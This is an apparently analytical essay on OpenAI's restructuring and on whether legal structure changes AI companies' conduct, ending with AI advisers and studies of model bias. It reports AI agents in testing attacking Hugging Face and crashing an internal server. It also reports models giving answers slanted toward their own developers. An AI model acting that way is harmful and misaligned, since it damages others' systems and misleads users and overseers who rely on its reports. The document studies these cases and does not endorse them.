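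The result is better for the public than the first plan in every row. The Not For Private Gain statement, signed by Tyler Whitmer of Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology and others, called it a "substantial improvement". The statement still concluded that the restructuring "plainly does not advance" the charitable mission, because OpenAI had kept the ability to serve the mission but had lost some of the rules that stopped it from doing otherwise.

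OpenAI's defense is largely financial. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, valued the Foundation's stake at about $130 billion and pointed out that it would grow with the business. He also said the Foundation now had a direct path to major resources "before AGI arrives".

Whether the charity got a good price depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose the old caps would have let everyone else take at most $2 trillion in total (the real figure is secret). If OpenAI were worth $1 trillion, the charity's old 2% would be worth $20 billion and its new 26% would be worth $260 billion. If OpenAI were worth $5 trillion, the old terms would give the charity $3 trillion and the new ones $1.3 trillion. The old terms are better for the charity if OpenAI is worth more than about $2.7 trillion, though a large warrant would raise that figure. Even so, the charity has probably gained if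 OpenAI does well and lost if OpenAI takes over much of the economy, which is the possibility the caps were meant for.

Not For Private Gain also raised the concern that the warrant rewards speed, since the committee that can stop a release belongs to the charity that would receive the extra shares. In most circumstances this danger seems minor, because a tenfold rise over 15 years requires growth of about 17% a year, and delaying one model by three months would seldom decide whether OpenAI reached the target. The incentive to avoid a delay would be much stronger if the share price were just short of the target in the last year.

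Taylor called the result the strongest mission-focused governance in the industry. The Foundation's formal powers lend his claim some support. It appoints every director of the business and can stop a release, while Anthropic's trust chooses four of seven directors. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The old board arguably tried to in November 2023, but the outcome rather supports Weissman's conclusion.

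### The same people on both boards

Most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the business, so if the Foundation ever has to overrule the business, they will be overruling a board they belong to. Until September 2026, every Foundation director except Kolter sat on both boards. The agreement requires directors who sit on both to take yearly training on their duties to each board, provided by the business's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

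In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Vélez runs Nubank and Vince runs BNY, two financial companies that are OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain (2026) counted six of ten directors with commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. The agreement requires most directors of the business to be independent but lets the board of the business decide who is.

On 9 September the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher and former Anthropic trustee. He sits only on the Foundation's board, so his appointment met the requirement for a second such director about seven weeks before the deadline. He also knows far more about how AI systems go wrong than most company directors. But the board now had 11 members, so he and Kolter would need the support of four others to win a vote.

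An *OpenAI Report Card* from October 2026 judged that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. The coalition EyesOnOpenAI probably published it. The report card mentions its writers' own May 2026 letter to Bonta and criticizes OpenAI's contract with the chip company Cerebras, which the coalition asked Bonta to investigate (Russell, *OpenAI skeptics ask Calif. AG Bonta to investigate execs' ties*). The coalition had opposed the restructuring from the beginning, so its low marks are unsurprising.

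The Cerebras contract deserves attention regardless of who did the grading. OpenAI agreed to the $20 billion deal about two months after signing the agreement with Bonta. According to the report card, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo all held personal stakes in Cerebras. The deal may have been good for OpenAI, but directors who own shares in other companies have one more reason to consider interests other than the mission.

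### Has anyone used the power to stop a release?

Kolter testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay" of a model. It had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review. He said nobody had pushed back.

This is the best evidence that the committee does something. But it doesn't test the new structure, because the committee could already stop releases before October 2025, and OpenAI hasn't said which models were delayed or when. The lack of pushback also tells us little about what would happen in a serious dispute, since management can easily agree to a two-week delay if it barely affects OpenAI. Marlstone's founders would learn more from one long delay that Petra had fought.

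A power over releases can take effect too late. The models responsible for the July attack on Hugging Face were still in testing. On 27 June, OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed the tests three days later. The committee's authority covers development as well as release, so it could have stepped in if it had known. In September, Not For Private Gain still couldn't find out whether anyone had told the committee.

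Part-time directors can't watch thousands of employees by themselves, and the same update found no public evidence that the Foundation had hired anyone to help them. Taylor testified that the business "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organization. That description is strange because the nonprofit's committee is supposed to be able to stop the business.

The attorneys general may not be much better informed. OpenAI promised to meet regularly with Bonta's office and give it timely information about the company's operations. But the California Attorney General's November 2026 lawsuit over the attack alleges that OpenAI thwarted the state's investigation and answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. If a court finds this is true, the promise of regular meetings will look much less valuable.

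### The Foundation's money

The value of the Foundation's stake has grown faster than its spending. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026 at a valuation of $852 billion. If all of that money bought new shares, the Foundation's stake fell from 26% to about 22% of the company, but its value rose to roughly $190 billion.

OpenAI had announced that the Foundation would first commit $25 billion to curing diseases and to AI resilience, or helping society withstand the risks of AI. It gave no timetable. In March the Foundation made its first full-time hires, including OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to lead the resilience work, and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. At $1 billion a year, the $25 billion would last until about 2051.

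A billion dollars is about half a percent of the Foundation's wealth. If the Foundation were subject to the 5% rule for American private foundations, it would have to spend about $9.5 billion a year. A slow first year is easy to excuse, because shares in a private company are hard to sell and a new foundation that hurried might waste a lot of money. But it is hard to reconcile with Taylor's argument. Altman said in an August 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have a system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, the Foundation will have spent less than 1% of its resources before AGI arrives.

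### What Musk's lawsuit left undecided

Elon Musk asked a federal court to reverse much of this history. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by using gifts meant for a charity's purpose to build a business that enriched them. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit as much as $150 billion. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also asked the court to remove both men from their jobs and dismantle the for-profit company.

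On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, nine jurors decided unanimously in less than two hours that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted it and dismissed the case, including the claim that Microsoft had helped. Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, according to The Decoder (2026).

The jurors stopped at the first question on their form. The Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) explains that Musk had three years to sue over the alleged breach of trust. He argued that the breach wasn't complete until Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023. OpenAI answered that he should have sued long before 2024, because his direct donations had ended in 2017 and it had set up the for-profit company in 2019.

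A time limit like this works better for a single broken promise than for a structure that changes in steps. In 2019 OpenAI could have told a worried donor that the charity still controlled everything, and by 2024 it could tell the same donor that it was too late to complain. The notice period for the attorneys general partly solves this problem because they can examine a change before it happens.

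Therefore, nobody has ruled on whether Musk's $38 million created a charitable trust. OpenAI's lawyers said the money came without conditions. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* adds that the verdict leaves open whether donors to a nonprofit AI laboratory can challenge its conversion into a business.

A victory for Musk wouldn't have settled which structure is best either. The court would have found that OpenAI's leaders broke a promise, not that the promised structure would have served humanity better. Unwinding the company might also have put in doubt the safety conditions that Bonta had obtained a few months before the trial.

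### Telling revision from abandonment

Suppose Marlstone's directors want to lift its profit cap and end the trust's power over the board, and the reason they give is that the company now has many rivals. The trustees should ask whether that reason justifies both changes. More competition may justify offering investors better terms, but it doesn't explain why the trust should lose its power over the board.

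OpenAI's first plan, from December 2024, does badly on this test. The arrival of rivals could justify ordinary shares, but OpenAI also had to show that it couldn't raise enough money while the charity was in control. It then raised $122 billion with the charity still appointing the whole board. This suggests that the first plan would have given up too much of the charity's control. It doesn't prove that the October 2025 compromise did, because investors might have refused to accept the stronger control the charity had in 2019.

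The trustees could also ask the directors to restore the old rule if the old conditions return. Directors who sincerely think the cap is unnecessary while Marlstone has rivals should be willing to bring it back if Marlstone comes to dominate the market. OpenAI's warrant does a little of this by giving the charity more if the company becomes vastly more valuable. But the warrant depends on the share price rather than on whether OpenAI has rivals, and it doesn't limit what investors can earn.

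It also matters who could have refused the change. Petra and the fund would both gain from lifting Marlstone's cap, so their agreement is weak evidence that the change serves the mission. The consent of trustees who gain nothing is better evidence, as long as they saw the company's finances and had time to consider other options. In OpenAI's case, the attorneys general came closest to this role. Jennings's office spent a year on its review and hired its own financial adviser, and both attorneys general got changes that OpenAI hadn't offered.

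Finally, somebody should write down what success would look like before the results come in. Not For Private Gain did this in November 2025, when it named five signs that OpenAI was taking its new structure seriously. Ten months later, the record looked like this:

| Sign to look for | Public record by September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Directors keep their two roles separate | No information |
| A new independent director with relevant expertise | Christiano's appointment |
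| An independent chief executive for the Foundation | Nobody appointed |
| Staff and experts for the safety committee | No evidence of any |
| More openness, including about the warrant and the committee's powers | Key documents still secret |

Critics chose these signs, but they chose them beforehand, which makes them a fairer standard than criteria picked after a year of bad news. OpenAI clearly met one of the five. It may also have met the first and fourth, but outsiders can't see enough to judge. OpenAI could settle the matter by publishing what the committee has done and who works for it.

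The next revision may come soon. OpenAI's finance chief told employees in August 2026 that the company would be public in 2027 or sooner. New investors may want the Foundation to give up some of its rights, such as its sole power to appoint directors or the safety committee's approval right. The directors could agree to reduce the appointment power only after giving Bonta's office 21 days' notice. The agreement also requires advance notice of a material change to the committee's authority, but sets no number of days.

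## Whether legal structure changes what AI companies do

Two attorneys general and dozens of civic groups worked hard on OpenAI's structure. Most of that work was wasted if OpenAI would have behaved the same way under any of the versions they argued about. Some legal scholars suspect it would have, because AI companies need so much money and such scarce staff that they end up putting profit first under any charter.

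### How a company drifts toward profit

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter published in the *Harvard Law Review* in 2025, gives a detailed version of this argument. It starts from a theory by Luigi Zingales and Oliver Hart, who is known for his work on incomplete contracts. They wanted to explain why a company with good intentions tends to lose them after it sells shares to the public.

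Suppose Marlstone's shares trade at $100, and a bidder who plans to abolish the safety panel offers $110. One shareholder would mind losing the panel as much as losing $30, so she would refuse if the decision were hers alone. But she is one of a million shareholders, and her choice will almost certainly not change the outcome, so she takes the extra $10. She would refuse only if she had more than a one-in-three chance of deciding the outcome. The others reason the same way, and the bidder gets the company even though each of them would have refused if the decision were theirs alone. Marlstone's board may expect this and abolish the panel itself, to keep the share price too high for a bidder. Hart and Zingales add that many directors believe they have a duty to maximize shareholder value, so a company can drift toward putting profit first even if nobody bids for it.

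Founders can resist by moving power from the shareholders to the board or to a controlling owner, as OpenAI and Anthropic both tried to do. According to the chapter, ordinary shareholders are less of a danger to them than "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own a valuable stake in the company and whose work it can't do without.

A Marlstone engineer might hold shares worth $5 million. An early release with a 90% chance of doubling the share price and a 10% chance of bankrupting the company would raise the expected value of those shares to $9 million. An engineer who gets only a salary would gain nothing from the release and could lose their job, so they would rather wait. OpenAI's valuation rose from $29 billion to at least $80 billion in about a year, which gave its staff a strong reason to think like investors. Staff also had more leverage than investors because they could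 leave, as did Microsoft because it supplied the computing power. Altman once told an interviewer that losing access to Microsoft's servers would effectively paralyze OpenAI's work.

This fits the events of November 2023 well, though the chapter presents its account of them as speculation. It also gives reason to worry about the votes Anthropic's employees now have on protections for the trust. But the theory assumes employees care mostly about their shares, and several of OpenAI's leading safety researchers left in 2024 anyway.

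The chapter suggests paying these people differently. Marlstone could give its engineers extra shares after three years if the company had met its safety goals, and fewer if it had caused accidents. Somebody would have to judge the results, preferably an outside body like Anthropic's trust, because a board that had already drifted from the company's mission might judge too leniently. But an engineer whose work caused a disaster in year ten would already have collected the shares in year three.

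Marlstone could also pay staff in cash, using money from lenders who agree to forgive the debt if it keeps its safety commitments. If it borrowed $1 billion this way, it would have to repay that amount if it broke the commitments, which wouldn't prevent a reckless release worth $3 billion. In another version, the debt turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission, which makes everyone else's shares worth less. Few investors want to lend on such terms, and the chapter concludes that people who think AI is dangerous shouldn't leave the problem to private arrangements.

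### What Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have in common

Lévesque compares the structures of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic with what the companies do, and finds that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favor of money. In *Coming Soon*, the announcement of that study, Lévesque (2026) expects share offerings to further weaken the companies' incentives to put the mission first.

The explanation is again the high cost of building AI. OpenAI lost about $134 for every $100 of revenue in 2024. Anthropic lost less than $4 for every $100 in the first nine months of 2026, before interest and taxes, so it depends less on new investors than OpenAI did. If the need for money causes the drift, Anthropic should now have more freedom to follow its mission, unless its new public shareholders pressure it instead.

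*Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI spent two years insisting that advertising was incompatible with trustworthy AI, then announced personalized ads in January 2026, less than three months after its recapitalization. OpenAI's directors must put the mission first only in safety and security decisions, and they could easily regard advertising as neither. In an abstract posted on LexBlog, Andrew Muchin Goldblatt argues that OpenAI's new structure "generates real friction but fires on the wrong triggers", and the advertising decision seems to fit that criticism.

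Anthropic promised in February 2026 to keep Claude free of ads. This may be due to its customers rather than to a better legal structure than OpenAI's. Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses, while most of ChatGPT's users pay nothing, so the promise cost Anthropic much less than it would have cost OpenAI.

The companies also all do military work. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, found close ties between the military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, using records that The Intercept had sued to obtain. A charity controls OpenAI and a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, while Google and xAI have neither arrangement.

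Similar conduct by companies with different legal structures is weaker evidence against the importance of structure than it seems, because structure may change only a few decisions. Suppose Anthropic's trust would change one important decision in 50. A researcher who compared ten decisions would have an 18% chance of finding at least one that the trust had changed. Anthropic designed the trust for extreme events, so it was least likely to affect the ordinary practices that are easiest to compare.

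Lévesque's remedies include shareholder activism and the stricter disclosure rules for listed companies. Activists can't win a general vote at Anthropic while the founders hold 50.1%, so securities law looks more promising there. If Marlstone falsely told investors that it never released a model without the panel's consent, shareholders who lost money when the truth came out could sue. But the suit would cover only their own losses, so people harmed by the model would get nothing from it.

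### DeepMind and xAI

Google bought DeepMind in 2014 and paid for its large losses. DeepMind's managers then spent years asking for more independence. *What's going on at Google's AI unit called DeepMind?* (Singh, 2021) cites The Wall Street Journal in reporting that they proposed a partial spinout and a legal structure that nonprofit groups use. According to The Verge's account, reposted by techyes, the founders thought no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google ended the talks in late April 2021. An ethics board made up mostly of Google executives would review DeepMind's work.

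DeepMind had little to bargain with, because Google already owned it and could decide whatever the two sides hadn't agreed on. But DeepMind's managers spent years asking for legal control and Google refused, so both sides evidently expected an independent DeepMind to make some decisions that Google wouldn't like. DeepMind still did good work for the public without that control. Three months after losing the argument, it began giving away its predictions of protein shapes, which biologists all over the world now use.

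Elon Musk, who had no owner to persuade, registered xAI in Nevada in March 2023, and it became a benefit corporation the following month (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Its registered purpose was "to advance human scientific discovery and deepen understanding of the universe". Nevada's attorney general can sue a benefit corporation that departs from its mission, whereas Delaware's cannot (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

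CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had given up its benefit corporation status by May 2024, when Musk was suing OpenAI for abandoning its mission. The institute's July 2025 comparison still listed xAI as a benefit corporation. An organization that studies these companies closely had missed the change for more than a year, which suggests that the status had little visible effect on how xAI behaved. It probably never could have had much effect, because Musk began as the only director.

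Google refused for years to give up control of DeepMind, while hardly anyone noticed when Musk dropped his AI company's benefit corporation status. This suggests that rules about what directors may consider matter much less than the right to choose the directors. The skeptics are persuasive about benefit corporation status by itself, but less so about a trust or charity that can replace a board.

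### Companies that foundations own

Foundations have controlled large European companies for generations. The Carlsberg Foundation controls the brewer, and the Novo Nordisk Foundation has about 28% of the drug company's shares but 77% of its votes. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* summarizes research finding that such companies are relatively profitable. Some scholars also think they resist short-term pressure or stay loyal to the foundation's purpose better than other companies do. *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* (Steen Thomsen and colleagues, 2018) found that Danish foundation-owned companies replace their managers less often, rely less on debt and survive longer.

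Foundation-owned companies may survive longer partly because founders usually give foundations businesses that are already successful. Suppose that out of 100 new companies, 50 fail in their first 20 years and another 25 fail in the next 20. If foundations take over only companies that have lasted 20 years, half of those companies will reach 40, compared with a quarter of all companies, even if the foundations do nothing. OpenAI did not have this advantage, because its founders chose a charity before they had a product.

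The foundations' goals are different too. The Novo Nordisk Foundation funds scientific research with money from the company, so it usually benefits when the company earns more. In October 2025 it pushed out the chair and most of the independent directors because it thought the company was responding too slowly to its competitors. This is good evidence that a foundation can use its formal powers against a board, but an AI company's foundation may have to use them to slow the company down.

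Two findings from this research are still useful for designing an AI company. Foundation-owned companies seem to do better when the foundation's directors keep some distance from the company's managers, and when they think of themselves as the company's owners. OpenAI's charity has little distance from the business, because most of its directors also sit on the business's board. Anthropic's trustees have more distance, but their one-year terms may give them little time to feel like owners.

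*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) proposes turning the main AI laboratories into collectively owned nonprofits. It cites research suggesting that nonprofit and worker-run companies are more likely to meet people's real needs and respond to environmental problems. This may not apply to a company whose workers each own shares worth millions, since the amoral drift argument is about those workers. A nonprofit without such shares would avoid the problem, provided it could still hire the same people.

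### Safety policies and costly choices

If legal structure matters, it might show up in the safety policies that companies publish. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rated twelve of these policies in December 2025, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

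The company with the trust came first, which would happen one time in twelve if structure were unrelated to the scores. But the ratings measure companies' promises rather than their actions, and the promises are often loose. Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" for major steps like pausing development. Several companies measure their risks relative to their competitors' risks, so they could all become less careful together. Some policies became weaker without a clear explanation. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own policy, which may give companies a reason to keep the wording vague.

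Choices that cost a company money are better evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos, from the public because of its ability to find security flaws in software. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said in NBC News coverage that Anthropic had left out many details needed to check its claims. Withholding the model meant giving up sales, but it also advertised the model's capabilities to potential customers.

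Anthropic took a larger risk in its dispute with the Pentagon. In February 2026 the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic insisted on exceptions for the mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon, which it said contained similar limits.

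Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. Hegseth's declaration put much more at risk, because military contractors might also have had to drop Claude. The company therefore took a serious risk for a principle, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI companies always choose money.

It is harder to say that Anthropic's legal structure made it refuse the Pentagon's terms. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, publicly refused them himself, and nothing suggests that the trustees had to push him. The chief executive of an ordinary company could have refused too, since courts rarely second-guess such decisions. The structure may have made refusing safer for him, because investors elected only one of Anthropic's directors and couldn't have replaced the board over it, but it would have protected him just as well if he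 had accepted.

### Why the comparison is weak

Most AI companies have conventional legal structures, which leaves few unusual ones to compare them with. In *4% of AI Startups Prioritize Social Interests in Corporate Structure*, Idris found structures that prioritize social interests at only four of 96 American AI startups. Even if all four behaved well, that could easily be due to chance rather than their legal structure.

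Founders also choose the structure and the people who work under it. As Time notes, all seven of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. They would probably have run a fairly cautious company under an ordinary charter, at least at first. If cautious founders tend to write unusual charters, companies with unusual charters will behave more cautiously even if the charters have no effect.

Comparing one company before and after a change in its legal structure avoids some of this problem, but the competition changes too. OpenAI had few serious rivals when it capped its investors' profits and many when it removed the cap. Anything it did differently afterward could be due to the new structure or the new rivals.

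The evidence would be more convincing if a trust, charity or committee had forced a decision on managers who fought it. The delays that OpenAI's safety committee requested are weaker evidence because nobody resisted them. If Anthropic's founders left, that would also provide evidence, because the trust would stay in place while the people running the company changed.

Ben & Jerry's is the only earlier case of self-appointed guardians who could overrule investors, according to an abstract by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter posted on LexBlog. They conclude that the guardians harmed investors and achieved the opposite of their mission. If they're right, structure can change conduct a great deal, though for the worse. Their worry is the opposite of Lévesque's, which is that a mission's guardians will give way to investors.

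Researchers have studied a much larger sample of companies to learn whether a mission scares off investors. *Breaking with Shareholder Primacy* (Chen and Mezzanotti, 2026) covers all Delaware public benefit corporations and finds that they raise venture capital at twice the rate of traditional companies, partly because some investors want to do good. Investment in these companies rises when venture firms raise funds for that purpose, and falls after states adopt policies against such investing. This is somewhat reassuring for Marlstone's founders, but investors concede much less by accepting benefit corporation status than by accepting a trust that can replace the board. The finding also doesn't show how a company behaves once it has the money.

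### The next tests

Anthropic's share offering has begun to test whether legal structure changes what an AI company does. Sarah Kreps, who directs a technology policy institute at Cornell, said in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) that the real test comes when public benefit "becomes costly". The few publicly traded public benefit corporations won't offer much guidance. Warby Parker, for example, sells glasses, and its profits seldom conflict with the interests of humanity. Kreps also wonders whether AI companies will loosen their safeguards if they lose customers to Chinese models that answer any question.

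OpenAI could face a similar test before it sells shares. Fried told Fortune that if OpenAI's structure made it hard to get a reasonable price, he wouldn't be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement. If they refused and OpenAI sold shares anyway on worse terms, the structure would have stayed in place even though it cost investors money.

The hardest test of whether legal structure changes what AI companies do may already have begun. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models are safe to release. Some think the problem is fixable, and others want training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

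Stokel-Walker explains that an internal group at OpenAI assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or a deputy then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The charity's committee can still stop the release. It is less clear who has the final say at Anthropic. Kevin Frazier told Stokel-Walker that he hadn't seen an explicit rule in the prospectus requiring managers to defer to the board on such a decision.

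A competitor's release of a model as capable as the ones that worry these employees would test whether structure matters. If it has little effect, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should all release comparable models within a few weeks. If it matters, OpenAI's committee or the directors elected by Anthropic's trust should at some point block a release that management wants, and keep blocking it while the company loses customers. Outsiders would need to know who made the decision, because they would see the same delay if the chief executive had chosen to wait.

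A company could also avoid the question by keeping the model for its own use. Axios reports that staff are debating this option. The company would give up some sales but could still use the model to speed up its research. Anthropic told Axios that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the OpenAI agents were still in testing when they attacked Hugging Face. Hardly anyone outside the company could tell whether the trustees or the committee had objected.

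The employees' fears are a problem for the amoral drift argument. If it were right, people with valuable shares would want early releases, but many of them apparently don't. If most of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the company held a model back, they would have the same leverage that returned Altman to his job in 2023, even without formal power.

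## Whether an advanced AI system could serve as the oracle

Employees, trustees and attorneys general each know part of what is needed to make a good decision about an AI company, and most of them want something for themselves. A capable enough AI system might have more of the relevant knowledge and be less self-interested. OpenAI's founders toyed with a version of this idea early on.

In a 2019 interview with TechCrunch, Sam Altman said OpenAI had no idea how it might one day earn revenue. Benzinga reports that he had made investors a "soft promise" that OpenAI would build an intelligent system and then ask it how to earn them a return. The promise came up again in a January 2023 interview, according to Video Highlight's summary, *StrictlyVC in conversation with Sam Altman, part two (OpenAI)*. By then OpenAI had let other companies build on its imperfect early models, and those companies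 were finding uses for them, so people had started to work out how OpenAI could earn a return before any AI system could tell them.

In a letter to employees that OpenAI published in May 2025, Altman also recalled that many people could once imagine "an oracle that could tell scientists and presidents what to do", though it might be incredibly dangerous. He described this as an idea OpenAI had outgrown, because he now wanted to give everyone AI as a tool.

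A company that asked its own AI system how it should be governed would have trouble telling whether different advice would have turned out better. A president who consulted an oracle would have a similar problem, while investors could judge the oracle's advice by whether they made money. The company would also have trained the system giving the advice.

### What an AI adviser could do well

AI systems have now solved several famous open problems in mathematics, including some that experts had failed to solve for decades. Systems that capable would probably have useful advice for Marlstone's founders. The specialist Karnofsky wished for would need years to read everything on governance, and an AI adviser could read it much faster.

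An AI adviser could also compare far more designs than a lawyer, who might compare a dozen. The founders began with twelve versions of Marlstone. If they also have to choose an amendment threshold from 51% to 100%, a requirement of one to seven safety panel votes for a release, and a cash reserve of one to 24 months, they have 100,800 designs. The adviser could check them all and reject, for example, every design that lets the fund and the employees rewrite the charter on their own.

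An advanced AI system may be even better suited to looking for loopholes. Suppose Marlstone's charter requires the panel's consent before Marlstone releases a model. An AI adviser might notice that Marlstone could license the model to a partner, which could then release it without asking the panel. A lawyer could confirm this in minutes by reading the clause. Loopholes are like counterexamples in mathematics, which can be very hard to find but easy to check. But if the adviser finds no more loopholes, that doesn't prove there are none.

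The founders could also have copies of the system play Petra, the fund and the trustees in a thousand simulated disputes. If the panel gave in 400 times, they would know which clause to re-examine. They shouldn't conclude that the real panel has a 40% chance of giving in, because a copy playing the fund may not behave like people with ten billion dollars at stake. A good test would be whether such a simulation could predict that 700 OpenAI employees would threaten to leave in 2023, but today's models were trained on accounts of how that dispute ended.

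### Finding out what people want

An AI adviser could also help find out what the public thinks. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a test of this with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom, using a system named the Habermas Machine after the theorist Jürgen Habermas.

Each member of a small group, usually five people, wrote a paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafted many group statements, another predicted how each member would rank them, and the system used the predictions to simulate an election. The members then ranked the leading statements themselves and criticized the winner. The system used their criticisms to write new versions, and the members ranked those too.

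To compare the machine with human mediators, the researchers formed 75 groups of six, trained one randomly chosen member of each to write group statements, and offered that member a bonus for statements the group preferred. The other members chose the machine's statement over the trained member's 56% of the time. In one set of experiments with the machine, the share of groups in which everyone took the same side rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. Groups whose members only read each other's opinions moved no closer together. The machine also took account of minority opinions, which had a weight of about 29% in its first statements and 36% in its revised ones, while people in the minority made up 29% of a group on average.

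These are good results, but 56% is a modest win over amateurs. Groups also seemed to move closer together when the human's statement won, so the procedure may account for much of the benefit. The system can't check facts. Tessler and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the experiment with 200 people who matched the British population, but they left out the expert testimony that a citizens' assembly normally hears. Marlstone's committee would depend heavily on such testimony.

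The system also needs a voting rule to combine the rankings. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* that the system's designers can choose a rule that gives minorities more weight. For an earlier version, researchers tried rules ranging from counting everyone equally to counting only the most dissatisfied member. A company that built its own mediator would therefore choose what counts as fair.

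Even perfect predictions wouldn't end the voting cycle among Marlstone's three groups, because the predicted rankings would contain the same cycle. A mediator might get around the cycle by drafting a fourth structure that everyone prefers. But the mediator might also draft a statement like "Marlstone needs strong and independent oversight", which all three groups could endorse without getting any closer to choosing a structure. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection from a critic, Volpe, that aiming for consensus may conflict with the purpose of deliberation.

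A more recent experiment was less encouraging. In *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 879 people in groups of three helped divide a real $7,200 among nine charities, with five minutes of online discussion per round. In the larger of the paper's two studies, each group tried two styles of AI facilitation and no facilitator. The AI facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted some charities' shares by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having one, mainly because the discussion felt more inclusive, although participation was no more equal. They also reported more trust in the process in the same conditions in which the AI shifted the allocations.

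The results may differ from those of 2024 because Parisi and colleagues used ordinary chat models in a quick conversation instead of a system trained to find common ground. But a company in a hurry would probably use an ordinary chat model. If one shifted the allocation of the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion commitment by 5.5 percentage points, it would move almost $1.4 billion, and the people it had influenced might feel that everyone had listened to them.

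A fair sample of the public may also be hard to recruit. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) describes a study in which people were less willing to join an AI-facilitated deliberation, especially if they were already skeptical of AI. Volunteers for an AI-run consultation about Marlstone would therefore probably like AI more than the public does. Participants would also still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes AI representatives that deliberate for them, but the public would then depend on AI systems to state its views as well as to combine them.

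### Answers that a computer can't check

When an AI system proves a theorem, mathematicians can put the proof into a formal language and have a computer check every step. The result of the check doesn't depend on whether the system's maker wanted the theorem to be true. But no program can check the claim that a trust would serve humanity better than a charity. Marlstone's founders could only adopt one and see how it did, and they would never learn how the other would have done.

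Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and on open-ended ones. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the agents' papers. Designing a charter is also open-ended, so this result gives some reason, though not a very strong one, to doubt that success in mathematics carries over to governance. A research paper is quite different from a charter, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models.

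Even with better models, the founders would still need a way to recognize good advice. Reviewers can judge a paper by reading it, but a charter's worst fault might not appear for ten years. Five correct choices in a row between two structures would be good evidence of an adviser's skill, since tossing a coin would produce that result only about 3% of the time. Five companies could try the adviser's recommendations at once to save time, but somebody would still have to decide which companies had succeeded.

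### Advisers that favor their makers

An adviser's bias matters more when nobody can check its answers. Finke and Casper (2026), in *Corporate Loyalty*, gave 21 models from seven AI companies 206 negative news stories about those companies and asked about the stories using 25 prompts. Other models then scored how favorable the answers were. A score of 1 would mean a model always defended its own company and always condemned the others.

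| Developer | Average bias toward itself |
|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 |
| Google, Meta, Alibaba | No significant bias |

The researchers registered their hypotheses and methods in advance, which makes the result harder to dismiss as luck. One of their examples comes close to asking a model about its maker's governance. They showed a DeepSeek model an article in which OpenAI accused DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data, and asked whether this was a reason to regulate DeepSeek more. The model's answer was no, and it cited the lawsuits OpenAI faced over its own use of copyrighted data. The researchers chose this example because it was unusually favorable. At all four companies with a significant bias, the newest model was the least biased. That could be progress or coincidence, or the newer models may be better at recognizing a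 test.

*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same kind of bias in practical advice. In one test, a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop within five years. Claude models gave lower probabilities when the company was Anthropic. GPT models showed no bias, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight bias against Google.

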